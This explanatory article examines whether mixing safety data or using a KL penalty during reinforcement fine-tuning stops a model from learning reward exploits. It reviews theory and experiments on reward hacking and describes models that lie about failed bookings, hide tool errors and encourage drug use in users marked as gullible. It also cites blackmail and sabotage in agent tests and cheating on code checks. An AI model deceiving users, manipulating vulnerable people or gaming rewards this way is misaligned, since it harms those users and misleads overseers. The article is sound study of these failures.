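# Can mixing in safety data offset a gameable reward during fine-tuning?

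## What a gameable reward is, and what the two safeguards are meant to do

Fine-tuning is further training for a language model that already works, usually to make it better at a task or to make users like its answers more. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of fine-tuning, the developer scores the model's answers and trains it to produce more like the high-scoring ones. The score is called the *reward*. A reward is *gameable* if the model can raise it through behaviour that the designers do not want, and that behaviour is called an *exploit*. A developer who suspects that a reward is gameable can use two familiar safeguards, which are mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data and adding a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

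Suppose a user asks a booking assistant for three tickets to *Hamilton*, but the ticketing tool returns an error because the database connection has failed. If the assistant reports the failure, the user tends to give it a poor rating. If it says the booking went through, the user, who can't see the error, is pleased. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a training environment built from cases like this one, in which a second language model played the user and rated replies from 1 to 10. The assistant learned to give the false confirmation, which scored higher than the honest report.

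The users in that experiment were simulated, but companies also train on ratings from real users. OpenAI trained an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, partly on a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days of release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed several changes acting together and judged that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

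### How training on a reward works

As OpenAI describes the procedure, the developer gives the model a prompt and has it write several responses, and a scoring system rates each one. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated responses more probable and poorly rated ones less so, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times.

Nothing in this loop checks why a response scored well. If one sampled reply is a false confirmation and earns a 9, the update makes false confirmations more likely, and the next round of samples contains more of them to reinforce. The exploit has to turn up by chance at least once before training can reinforce it, so a safeguard might work by keeping the exploit so rare that no sample ever contains it.

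Two training algorithms recur in the experiments. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples a group of answers to the same question and makes each one more or less likely depending on how far its score is above or below the group's average. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), learns from individual answers labeled "desirable" or "undesirable", so it doesn't need side-by-side comparisons.

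A little invented arithmetic shows what GRPO does with a lie. Suppose the assistant writes four replies after the tool error, three honest and one false, and the user rates the honest ones 2, 3 and 3 and the false one 8. The average is 4 and the standard deviation about 2.3. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the false reply about +1.7 and the honest ones between −0.4 and −0.9. Training therefore pushes the model toward the lie and away from all three honest replies, including the most tactful of them. Had all four replies been honest, the same calculation would have favoured the best-liked honest reply. (The *DeepSeekMath* runs sampled 64 answers per question, which gives a rare behaviour a good many chances to appear.)

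Williams and colleagues used KTO in rounds. In each round they collected conversations with the current version of the model, labelled the top-rated sixteenth as good and the bottom-rated sixteenth as bad, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with the new version. This is *on-policy* training, in which the model learns from its own outputs. In supervised fine-tuning, the model instead imitates a fixed set of texts that people or other models wrote. This difference affects what an experiment can prove, because in supervised training somebody has to put the bad behaviour, or something that hints at it, into the data. Under a gameable reward, the behaviour arises in the model's own samples, and the reward keeps reinforcing it throughout training.

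### True reward, proxy reward and gameability

The designers of the booking assistant want users to get tickets, or at least a correct explanation of why they didn't. A score that measured this perfectly would be the *true reward*. Nobody can compute it, so the designers train the assistant on the user's rating instead, which is the *proxy reward*.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) explains when a proxy is dangerous, using the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three, so the true reward is 1 point per room. If the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, a robot that cleans only the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and kitchen, by 1 proxy point to 0, even though the owner prefers the second robot by 2 points to 1. If the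 proxy instead gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, it still ignores the kitchen, but switching from one set of rooms to another can never raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward.

Their formal definition generalises this. A *policy* is a rule for behaving; for a language model, it is the set of probabilities that the model gives to possible answers. Write J(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

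J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then looks like an improvement, but π′ is the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues use "hackable" and "gameable" for the same property.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is ungameable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. By this definition, practically every reward used in training is gameable. A developer needs to answer the narrower question of whether training will actually reach the bad policy.

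*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a definition closer to that concern. It starts from a *base policy*, which for a language model is naturally the model before this round of training. A score counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy breaks that correlation and leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. The booking case fits this definition well. A high rating for an honest assistant mostly means that somebody got their tickets, but it means very little once the assistant has learned to announce bookings that never happened.

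Here, *reward hacking* means learning and using exploits during training on a gameable reward. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list reward gaming, specification gaming and reward overoptimisation among the term's synonyms and near-synonyms. They also point out that automatic checks do not remove the problem. A unit test, a small program that checks whether code gives the right output, looks more objective than a user's mood, but it inspects only the output, so a model can sometimes pass it without solving the task.

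### The two safeguards in one formula

*Safety data* consists of examples that teach harmless, honest or helpful answers, usually as chat. Some datasets give one good answer to imitate for each prompt. Others contain preference pairs, in which an annotator has marked the better of two replies. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, and PKU-SafeRLHF are public datasets of preference pairs. Williams and colleagues added both to their training by splitting each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example for KTO. *Data mixing* means interleaving safety data with the main training data in the same run.

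The other safeguard is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, the *reference model*, usually taken just before this training starts. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes how to calculate the divergence in practice. The developer samples an answer from the model in training, computes the answer's log-probability under both models, and takes the difference. The average difference over many answers is the divergence.

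With both safeguards in place, training maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ · L(π).

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model. A prompt x comes from the task, and y is π's answer. The proxy reward for that answer is r(x, y), and E denotes the average over prompts and answers. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the divergence just described, again averaged over task prompts, and β sets how strongly it is penalised. At β = 0 drift is not penalised, and a large β holds the model close to where it began. L(π) is the loss on the safety data, which falls as the model gives more probability to the safe answers in that set. It is subtracted because training maximises the whole expression. The weight λ sets how much the safety data counts. In practice a developer may shuffle safety examples into the training batches without choosing a value for λ, in which case their share of the data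 sets their weight.

As an example of the middle term, suppose the reference model falsely confirms a failed booking 1% of the time and the trained model does so 90% of the time. If each reply is counted as either false or honest, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.90/0.01) + 0.1 × log(0.10/0.99), or about 3.8 with natural logarithms. The figure would be the same if the reference model had falsely confirmed 99% of the time and training had reduced that to 10%, because a KL penalty measures distance from the starting point, not whether the model improved.

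An earlier form of this formula appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Its objective also had a reward, a KL term with weight β and a third term, weighted by γ, for mixed-in data. That data was ordinary pretraining text, added to guard against forgetting and repair a drop in scores on public language tasks. Only the KL term was meant to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, and so restrain gaming of the reward.

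Lambert notes that several 2026 systems trained to use tools, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, dropped the penalty altogether.

### Forgetting old lessons and learning a bad new one

People often recommend safety data for one of two quite different purposes, and it is easy to mistake evidence that it serves one for evidence that it serves the other.

Mixing in safety data is meant partly to stop the model from losing its earlier safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests, though less than malicious data does. Nothing in the harmless data rewards harm, but the refusals fade as the weights change to fit the new task. An obvious remedy is to include safety examples in the training. *GR-SAP* (2026) describes the aim of mixing as improving the model on the new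 task while preserving its existing safety alignment.

Mixing in safety data can be a powerful remedy for forgetting. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two open models on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, adding the same 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000. Mistral-7B's rate of complying with harmful requests ended on average 51 percentage points below the original model's, but its refusals of harmless requests that merely look risky rose by 53 points. When they instead trained the model to match the original's output scores on those 500 examples, a method related to the KL penalty, both rates moved by only about 5 points. Training on supplied answers can therefore make a model refuse far more than it originally did, while matching the original's scores mostly preserves its behaviour, including its faults.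 All of this training was supervised, with no reward to game, so the results are evidence only about forgetting.

The other job is to stop the model from learning an exploit that raises its reward. A model can learn such an exploit without forgetting anything. It may still refuse to explain how to build a bomb and say that lying is wrong when asked, yet falsely tell a customer that they have three seats at the Richard Rodgers Theatre.

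Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, make the distinction exact for an idealised case. They consider a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, a KL penalty, and a model that has reached the best possible value of the objective. They also assume that each way of answering has a fixed chance of succeeding and a fixed chance of being safe. If success and safety are statistically independent across the reference model's answers, average safety after training equals average safety before it. If they are not, safety can shift by at most

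|Cov(s, w)| / E[w],

where s is the chance that an answer is safe and w is a weight that rises with its chance of earning the reward. Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two vary together. For a maths problem there is little reason for it to be large, and in their experiments models trained on maths and code rewards held their safety on five sets of harmful prompts. After a failed booking, by contrast, the safe answer is precisely the one that scores badly. The theorem then promises no protection beyond the bound.

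The two jobs are also worth distinguishing because they may matter in different runs. Lambert reviews evidence that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because, of the many solutions that score well, it converges on ones close to the original model. Cho and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning eroded safety, so the tendency doesn't guarantee that safety is preserved. But if it holds, the runs most exposed to reward hacking may also be the ones with the least forgetting to prevent.

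In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues suggest treating the prevention of unwanted side effects from fine-tuning as preventing "catastrophic forgetting of alignment", though they doubt that keeping a model aligned is quite like keeping it good at a narrow task. Williams and colleagues mixed in safety data hoping to keep the model from exploring the most harmful behaviours. They found it of little use for that, but still expected developers to keep using it to prevent forgetting.

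### Three ways it can turn out

The safeguard may succeed completely, so that the assistant doesn't learn the exploit. For example, when the booking tool fails, the assistant reports the failure even though it would get a worse rating for doing so.

The exploit may instead survive only in some contexts. Williams and colleagues ran a version of their experiment with therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of simulated users were *gameable*, meaning they rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to identify those users and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating nearly everyone else properly. This would barely change an average over all users.

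The exploit may also remain even when the model does well on safety tests. *Safety benchmarks* are fixed public sets of questions that measure a model's harmlessness, honesty or tendency to flatter, and few of them involve a booking tool that has just returned an error. A model can improve on every benchmark and still lie about the tickets. This can happen because the exploit appears in only a few contexts, or because it appears throughout the task but no test resembles the task. OpenAI's evaluations before the GPT-4o release generally looked good, but none of those that could have delayed the launch measured sycophancy.

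## Checking whether the added data changes what the reward pays for

Adding safety data to a run doesn't change the task reward. After a failed booking, a false confirmation still scores higher than an honest report, even if the mix includes safety examples about explosives or insults. If the model can tell booking prompts from safety prompts, it can answer each kind in the way that scores best. The best-scoring behaviour on booking prompts is then the same whether safety data makes up none of the mix or 99% of it.

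To see why, write m for the share of safety prompts in the mix and suppose, for simplicity, that these prompts carry a reward of their own. The average reward of a policy π is

J(π) = (1 − m) · J_task(π) + m · J_safety(π).

If the model can change how it handles bookings and how it chats independently, the sum is largest when each part is at its maximum. Multiplying J_task by 1 − m shrinks every policy's task score by the same factor, so the same policy still scores highest on the task. The task reward stops mattering only at m = 1, when no task prompts remain. This *separability argument* assumes that the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, that it samples the exploit often enough for training to find it, and that training runs long enough to reach the best policy.

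### A worked example

Suppose that on booking prompts the exploit earns 1.0 and honest work earns 0.6, while on safety prompts a harmless answer earns 1 and a harmful one 0. These numbers are invented, purely to illustrate the argument. They give three policies the following average rewards:

| Share of safety data | Honest on bookings, harmless in chat | Cheats on bookings, harmless in chat | Cheats on bookings, harmful in chat |
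|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

When safety data makes up 75% of the mix, the largest share Williams and colleagues tried, a policy that is honest everywhere earns 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.90. A policy that cheats on bookings but answers the safety prompts well earns 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.00. The two policies differ only on bookings, so the gap between them is 0.4 × (1 − m), where m is the share of safety data. Adding more safety data shrinks this gap but never reverses it.

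The last column shows that with the safety data, a model that is harmful in chat scores much lower, whereas it would otherwise score as well as one that isn't. The highest-scoring model is therefore one that is harmless in chat but lies about bookings, and it would pass a safety test made up of chat questions.

All this assumes that cheating earns more reward than honesty. A developer can check by scoring honest and exploitative replies to the same task prompts before training starts. The answer isn't always obvious. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models with GRPO in three environments adapted from those of Williams and colleagues, with half the simulated users gameable. In the therapy-like environment, larger models earned high ratings while giving much less harmful encouragement than small ones, and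 simply asking the user a question tended to raise the rating. Harmful behavior still earned some extra reward, though, since the highest-scoring model in each family was also the most harmful.

### What the theory of mixed training supports

In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) cite a 1959 theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus that a single policy is best from every starting state. If each prompt is a starting state, changing the mix of prompts cannot change which policy is best. This applies to models that can represent any policy. A more restricted model may be unable to represent the policy that is best everywhere, and the best policy it can represent may well depend on the mix.

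A KL penalty doesn't undo the argument. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use a standard formula for the best policy under a reward and a KL penalty:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Everything on the right-hand side concerns the single prompt x. The penalty can hold down the exploit on a booking prompt, but the safety prompts elsewhere in the mix have no influence there.

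*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how much adding a safety term to supervised fine-tuning can worsen a model's fit to its task data. The limit is a sum over the prompts that appear in both the safety data and the task data. If they share no prompts, the sum is zero and the safety term does not worsen the fit, provided the model is flexible enough to fit both datasets. The paper's experiments with Llama-2-7B used general instructions as a stand-in for safety data. Mixing them in did the least harm when the task was editing code, and more when the task prompts were also general instructions.

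Chen and colleagues consider low overlap desirable because it preserves the model's skill at the task. When the reward is gameable, that skill includes the exploit, so low overlap preserves the exploit too.

### Telling the prompts apart

The result of the worked example changes if the model cannot distinguish the prompts and must behave badly on all of them or none. Only the first and last policies in the table are then possible, and the honest one gets more reward once safety data makes up more than two sevenths of the mix, or about 29%.

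Models can tell prompts apart by very slight cues. In follow-up experiments, Williams and colleagues varied how the therapy chatbot could recognise gameable users. In one version, the user profiles differed only in favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster from this arbitrary cue than from profiles that described gameable users as gullible. When the only cues were faint ones in what the user wrote, the model struggled to identify gameable users after one message but had no trouble after two turns.

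Williams and colleagues also ran a version in which the opening messages were identical, so the model had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It made many more mistakes. About 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users were harmful. They expect these figures to depend on how common gameable users are, because an unsure model does better by assuming the more likely kind of user. The share of safety data in the mix could therefore matter a great deal when the model has trouble telling users apart.

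A conversation containing a tool error looks very little like a chat question about explosives. If a simple classifier can sort the safety prompts from the task prompts, a language model almost certainly can too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, reports a similar result from supervised training. Models trained on insecure code mixed with harmless chat behaved well on ordinary questions but often badly when the prompt resembled the coding data.

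### Habits that carry over from chat

The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on chat may change what it does elsewhere even when it can tell the prompts apart. Anthropic's Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests where they worked as agents with access to email and other tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reported that training on 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests cut the rate of this behaviour from 22% to about 1%. Training on 3 million tokens of chat in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas worked as well. Adding tool definitions to chat-based safety training also helped, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

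This is good evidence that harmlessness can spread from chat to quite different settings. However, Kutasov and colleagues traced the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, not to a reward for it. They say they don't believe these methods would reduce the risk of reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

The influence of safety data may also weaken during a run. Under GRPO, if every sampled answer to a safety prompt earns 1, all of them match the group average and the prompt produces no update. A booking prompt, however, keeps producing updates toward lying as long as the model samples both honest and false replies. With other training methods, updates from safety prompts don't stop so completely, but the model generally learns less from examples it already handles well.

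To test for carry-over, a developer can train a copy of the model on the safety data alone and measure how often it lies after a failed booking. If the rate doesn't fall, there is nothing to carry over. A full run would give stronger evidence if the exploit stayed rare to the end even though the model kept sampling it and it kept scoring well. A comparison run with the same amount of neutral chat in place of the safety data would show whether the safety content was responsible.

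### An exploit that never turns up

Safety data might instead make the exploit so unlikely that training never reinforces it. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models wrote code to solve arithmetic puzzles and could also rewrite the puzzle or the test that checked the answer. Only two of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning learned to cheat. The researchers then took models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 sample solutions, 1.2% of which used a cheat, and trained them on the same gameable reward. Several began cheating within 100 steps, and two ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, although Llama3.1-8B still did not cheat. Cheating earned reward in both cases, but the examples had made some models much more likely to try it.

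Safety training can counteract a gameable reward. Eshuijs and colleagues ran two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training in their therapy environment, and both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. Chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful exploitation. In the other two environments, though, larger chat models exploited gameable users more than smaller ones did. All of this safety training came before the run, so the comparison supports the mechanism but does not test mixing in safety data.

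The protection is fragile because it depends partly on the runs being short. Each of these runs sampled 3,000 replies, about 1,500 of them to gameable users. If a model produces the exploit once in 1,000 replies, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,500 is about 78%. At once in 100,000, the chance falls to 1.5%, but a run that sampled a million replies would almost certainly contain it. One appearance may not be enough for the exploit to take hold, but a longer run would probably contain more of them.

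The training method also matters. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that KTO, as Williams and colleagues used it, could reinforce a rare, high-scoring exploit from any of a round's 160 conversations. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO instead, comparing only five replies to the same prompt.

Developers need to count exploits in the sampled replies throughout training, because samples taken before training did not reliably predict the outcome across models. In the therapy environment, one 4-billion-parameter model showed no increase in selective harm for the first half of training, but its rate then rose sharply and passed those of two smaller models. If the exploit count stays at zero, a plausible explanation is that the model hasn't found the exploit. A developer could test this by training a copy of the model on a few examples of the exploit and then resuming the original training. If cheating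 then spreads, the reward already favored the exploit.

### Limits of time and capacity

A run can also end before the model has learned what the task reward favours. With a fixed number of training steps, 75% safety data leaves a quarter as many task prompts. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on the number of steps one simple training method needs. The bound grows with the square of a measure of how poorly the training prompts cover the situations of interest. Cutting the task's share from 100% to 25% quadruples that measure and makes the bound 16 times as large. This is a worst-case guarantee, and their bound for another method, natural policy gradient, doesn't depend on coverage.

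Research on weighting examples in supervised learning also suggests that the mix matters most early on. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that giving some training examples more weight than others affected networks early in training, but that the effect faded over further passes through the data if the network could separate the training examples. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the fading mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports a similar result on a standard image dataset. None of these experiments involved a gameable reward, but they suggest that a difference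 between runs with different mixing shares at step 500 may be gone by step 5,000.

Model capacity is a separate limit. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies simple linear networks that learn several tasks by minimising a weighted sum of their losses. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best possible loss whatever the loss weights. With fewer units, the tasks compete, and the loss weights help determine which tasks fall short of their best loss. The first result also holds for more complicated networks if they are wide enough. A large language model probably has ample capacity to learn a rule as simple as "confirm the booking anyway", but a small model, or one in which the developer trains only a few added parameters, might not have enough.

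The mixing share may affect a real run even when it has no effect on the theoretical optimum. In experiments across a range of model sizes, *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that tuning the weights on each task or domain was key to getting the best performance.

To test whether time is the reason, a developer can compare mixes after the same number of task updates rather than the same number of total steps. If the difference in cheating disappears, the safety data was only slowing task training. If the difference remains but shrinks as both runs continue, the protection is still temporary. If the protection comes from a capacity limit, it should weaken when the developer repeats the experiment with a larger model or more trainable weights.

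### Safety data about the task itself

The separability argument fails outright if the safety data contains failed bookings that the model cannot distinguish from those in the task. Honesty then sometimes gets the higher reward and lying sometimes does, even on the same prompt. Suppose the safety data scores an honest report at 1 and a false confirmation at 0. If a fraction q of all failed bookings come from the safety data, an honest report receives an average reward of 0.6(1 − q) + q, and a false confirmation receives 1 − q. Honesty has the higher average reward once q exceeds two sevenths, the same 29% as before, but as a share of the failed bookings alone.

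If every task prompt in the 75% mix is a failed booking, this requires a little over 10% of the whole mix, or about 13% of the safety data. Under GRPO, the threshold would be closer to half of the failed bookings, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which puts the scores for each prompt on a common scale. The task's advantage of 0.4 for lying then has as much effect as the safety data's advantage of 1 for honesty.

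These examples, unlike more chat about explosives, change which answer gets the higher reward on a booking prompt, as a direct penalty on the exploit would. They have to look like the task in every way the model can detect, including the tool calls and the wording of the error. If the safety examples mention a "database error" and the task's tool reports a "connection failure", the model could learn to report the first honestly and lie about the second. If the safety examples are keeping the model honest, replacing them with the same number of ordinary chat examples should make it lie again.

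## Mixing safety data into training on user feedback

In theory, general safety data can't stop a model from learning an exploit if the model can tell safety prompts from task prompts and training runs long enough. In the most direct test of this, Williams and colleagues trained a chat model on ratings from simulated users, added public safety data to every round, and measured how often the model still lied to users or encouraged them to do harmful things. The added data reduced this behaviour slightly in some settings and not at all in others, yet the model's scores on public safety benchmarks improved.

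### Four kinds of conversation

The booking assistant with the failing tool was one of four training environments. In *therapy-talk*, a user tells a therapy chatbot about an ongoing problem, such as drinking, gambling or theft, and hopes to hear that giving in is fine. In *action-advice*, the user is undecided about a risky step. In one example, a transplant patient asks about skipping a dose of their anti-rejection drug. A separate model then predicts whether the user goes ahead, and users who do report enjoying it, which can raise their later ratings. In *political-questions*, the user asks for the chatbot's opinion in wording that reveals the user's own ideology.

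Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote about 130,000 opening situations for these conversations, enough that no run repeated one. The model being trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters that had already been through safety training. A second copy of Llama rated the replies in three of the environments. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated them in action-advice, where Williams and colleagues found Llama too unrealistic.

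The rater scored each reply from 1 to 10 based on a short description of what the user wanted. A gameable user with a spending problem was described as someone who "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the rater assigned to each. If the rater assigned a probability of 50% to 7 and 50% to 8, the reward was 7.5.

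For bookings, the rater's prompt included the sentence "The user doesn't like errors." The assistant's instructions forbade it to give ticket details after a failed tool call, so its false confirmations broke an explicit rule. But the instructions also stated that the user couldn't see error messages and wouldn't know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it, which came close to making it clear why a lie would work.

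### What the model learned from the ratings

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, though it gave some bad advice in action-advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of KTO and then grew more extreme. In one conversation, a chef who had once overdosed told the therapy chatbot that a food critic was coming and that heroin used to help with the cooking. The trained model replied that "a small hit" was a great idea.

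The potential gain from such behaviour varied widely. The average rating of replies to failed bookings rose from 2.9 out of 10 for the original model to 8.3 for the trained model. It rose from 4.3 to 8.6 with gameable therapy users and from 6.8 to 9.6 with political users, but only from 8.4 to 9.5 in action-advice.

Williams and colleagues trained each model until its ratings stopped rising, then tested the version with the highest ratings, which a developer would probably choose. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the conversations for harm or deception, except in action-advice, where they counted how often the user took the harmful step. They also tried a simpler training method that imitates the best conversations and ignores the worst. It gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, so the exploits do not seem to be specific to KTO.

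Some exploits carried over to tasks the model had never trained on. After training on action-advice alone, the model earned a rating of 7.7 on failed bookings, and Williams and colleagues saw it consistently lie about them. But training on bookings left the action-advice rating unchanged at 8.4.

### When only 2% of users are gameable

The people who talk to a therapy chatbot are unlikely to all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues added users who wanted the chatbot to talk them out of the harmful behaviour. The chatbot could see notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

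When 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to treat them differently from other users. Training raised its average rating from 4.3 to 6.5 among gameable users and from 6.8 to 7.1 among the rest. A model trained only on gameable users averaged 8.6 among them but only 1.4 among the rest.

To illustrate this, Williams and colleagues wrote two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. Both sent the chatbot the same message, and only the character traits listed in the notes differed. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for facing the problem and suggested exploring its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and incompetent, and that he should yell at them more often.

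A related model, trained with 10% gameable users, advised a user who had never tried methamphetamine not to try it. When the researchers gave the user two character traits typical of gameable users, the model recommended the drug. When asked whether recommending substance use could ever be excusable, the model said it could not.

In a summary of their 2024 paper, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues report that harm to vulnerable users stayed almost the same whatever their share of the population. They argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than the share, since a language model can talk about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris. In an earlier version of the paper, they also wrote that the effect showed little sign of fading below a 2% share.

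The other 98% of users in effect supplied excellent safety data, because they brought the same kinds of problem to the same chatbot and gave high ratings to good advice. If so much well-matched data didn't protect the remaining 2%, general chat data seems unlikely to do better. The comparison is imperfect because the notes made it easy for the model to tell the two groups apart, but general chat data is even easier to tell apart from a therapy session.

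### Adding the safety data

Williams and colleagues converted HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF for use with KTO by labeling the preferred reply in each pair as a good example and the rejected reply as a bad one. The KTO paper recommends this conversion and reports that training on the converted data works as well as or better than a standard method that trains on pairs.

In each round, the researchers added these examples to the best-rated and worst-rated conversations with simulated users, then trained the model for one pass over the combined set. They tried several proportions of safety data, up to 75%, or 12 examples in a typical batch of 16.

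Williams and colleagues conclude that mixing in harmlessness data does not solve the problem. HH-RLHF slightly reduced harm in some environments but rarely helped much, even when it made up most of the training data, and it did not reduce harm in therapy-talk. PKU-SafeRLHF did little better.

The safety data may have slowed the exploit down. The researchers trained until the ratings levelled off and then picked the highest-rated version, so a delay of a few rounds would not show up in the final comparison. A developer who planned to stop after a small, fixed number of rounds might see more benefit than the researchers found, but relying on that would be risky.

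The four examples from users in the batch could still include harmful replies labeled "good", and the 12 safety examples did not correct those labels.

### Better benchmark scores with the same harm

Williams and colleagues also ran the trained models on three public tests. The first measures how far a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user hints at an answer. The second measures whether its feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of maths is kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. In the third, the model completes each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times, and the score is the number of sentences with at least one toxic completion. Lower scores are better on all three.

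| Model | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with HH-RLHF mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

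The therapy model with HH-RLHF data has the best score of the seven models on two of the tests and the second best on the other. It looks considerably safer than the original Llama model. The model was still encouraging users' addictions, but a developer who saw only these scores would conclude that the safety data had worked.

The drop in toxicity from 12% to 4% is too large to be sampling noise, because with 400 sentences the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points. The rise to 18% after therapy training without safety data is less certain, at a little over two standard errors.

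There is more reason to doubt the quiz result. When a user doubted the correct answer, accuracy fell by 28 points for the original model but only 1 point for the model trained with HH-RLHF data. But when a user suggested a wrong answer, the second model was 7 points more accurate than with no hint, and a wrong hint shouldn't improve accuracy. The model may have become worse at answering questions without hints, in which case part of its good sycophancy score reflects a weaker baseline.

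The benchmarks failed to detect harm even in models trained without safety data. The booking model's scores match the original model's to two decimal places, although the booking model lies about bookings and the original reports the error. The therapy model that targeted 2% of users also scores much like the original. Action-advice training improved all three scores. A developer therefore can't take an improvement on these tests, whatever its cause, as a sign that an exploit has weakened.

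A commenter on the summary suggested adding the traits of gameable users to each benchmark prompt. Williams and colleagues guessed that this would produce much worse scores but had not yet tried it.

### Filtering out the harmful conversations

If harmful replies labeled "good" cause the problem, a natural remedy is to remove them before training. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations in each round. They tried a yes-or-no question, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using some of the vetoed replies as examples of bad replies instead of discarding them.

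Filtering often helped more than mixing in safety data, but no version of it solved the problem or clearly beat the others. Filtering failed for different reasons in different environments.

In therapy-talk, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, and those that remained were mild. The model still came to produce extreme replies, until the filter was vetoing almost every conversation. Williams and colleagues think the model learned from differences among the mild replies. If a slightly indulgent reply always gets a higher reward than a firm one, training makes the model more indulgent, even past the point where the filter would veto its replies. This would mean that a developer could check every example in a dataset, find each one harmless, and still end up with a harmful model.

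With bookings, the filter rejected false confirmations and the model stopped making them, but it started talking users out of booking at all. The filter missed this, even though its instructions said that users couldn't see tool errors and gave hiding an error as an example of deception. For example, one user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and wondered whether reading so many subtitles would be tiring. When the tool failed, the model didn't mention the error. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film or a trailer.

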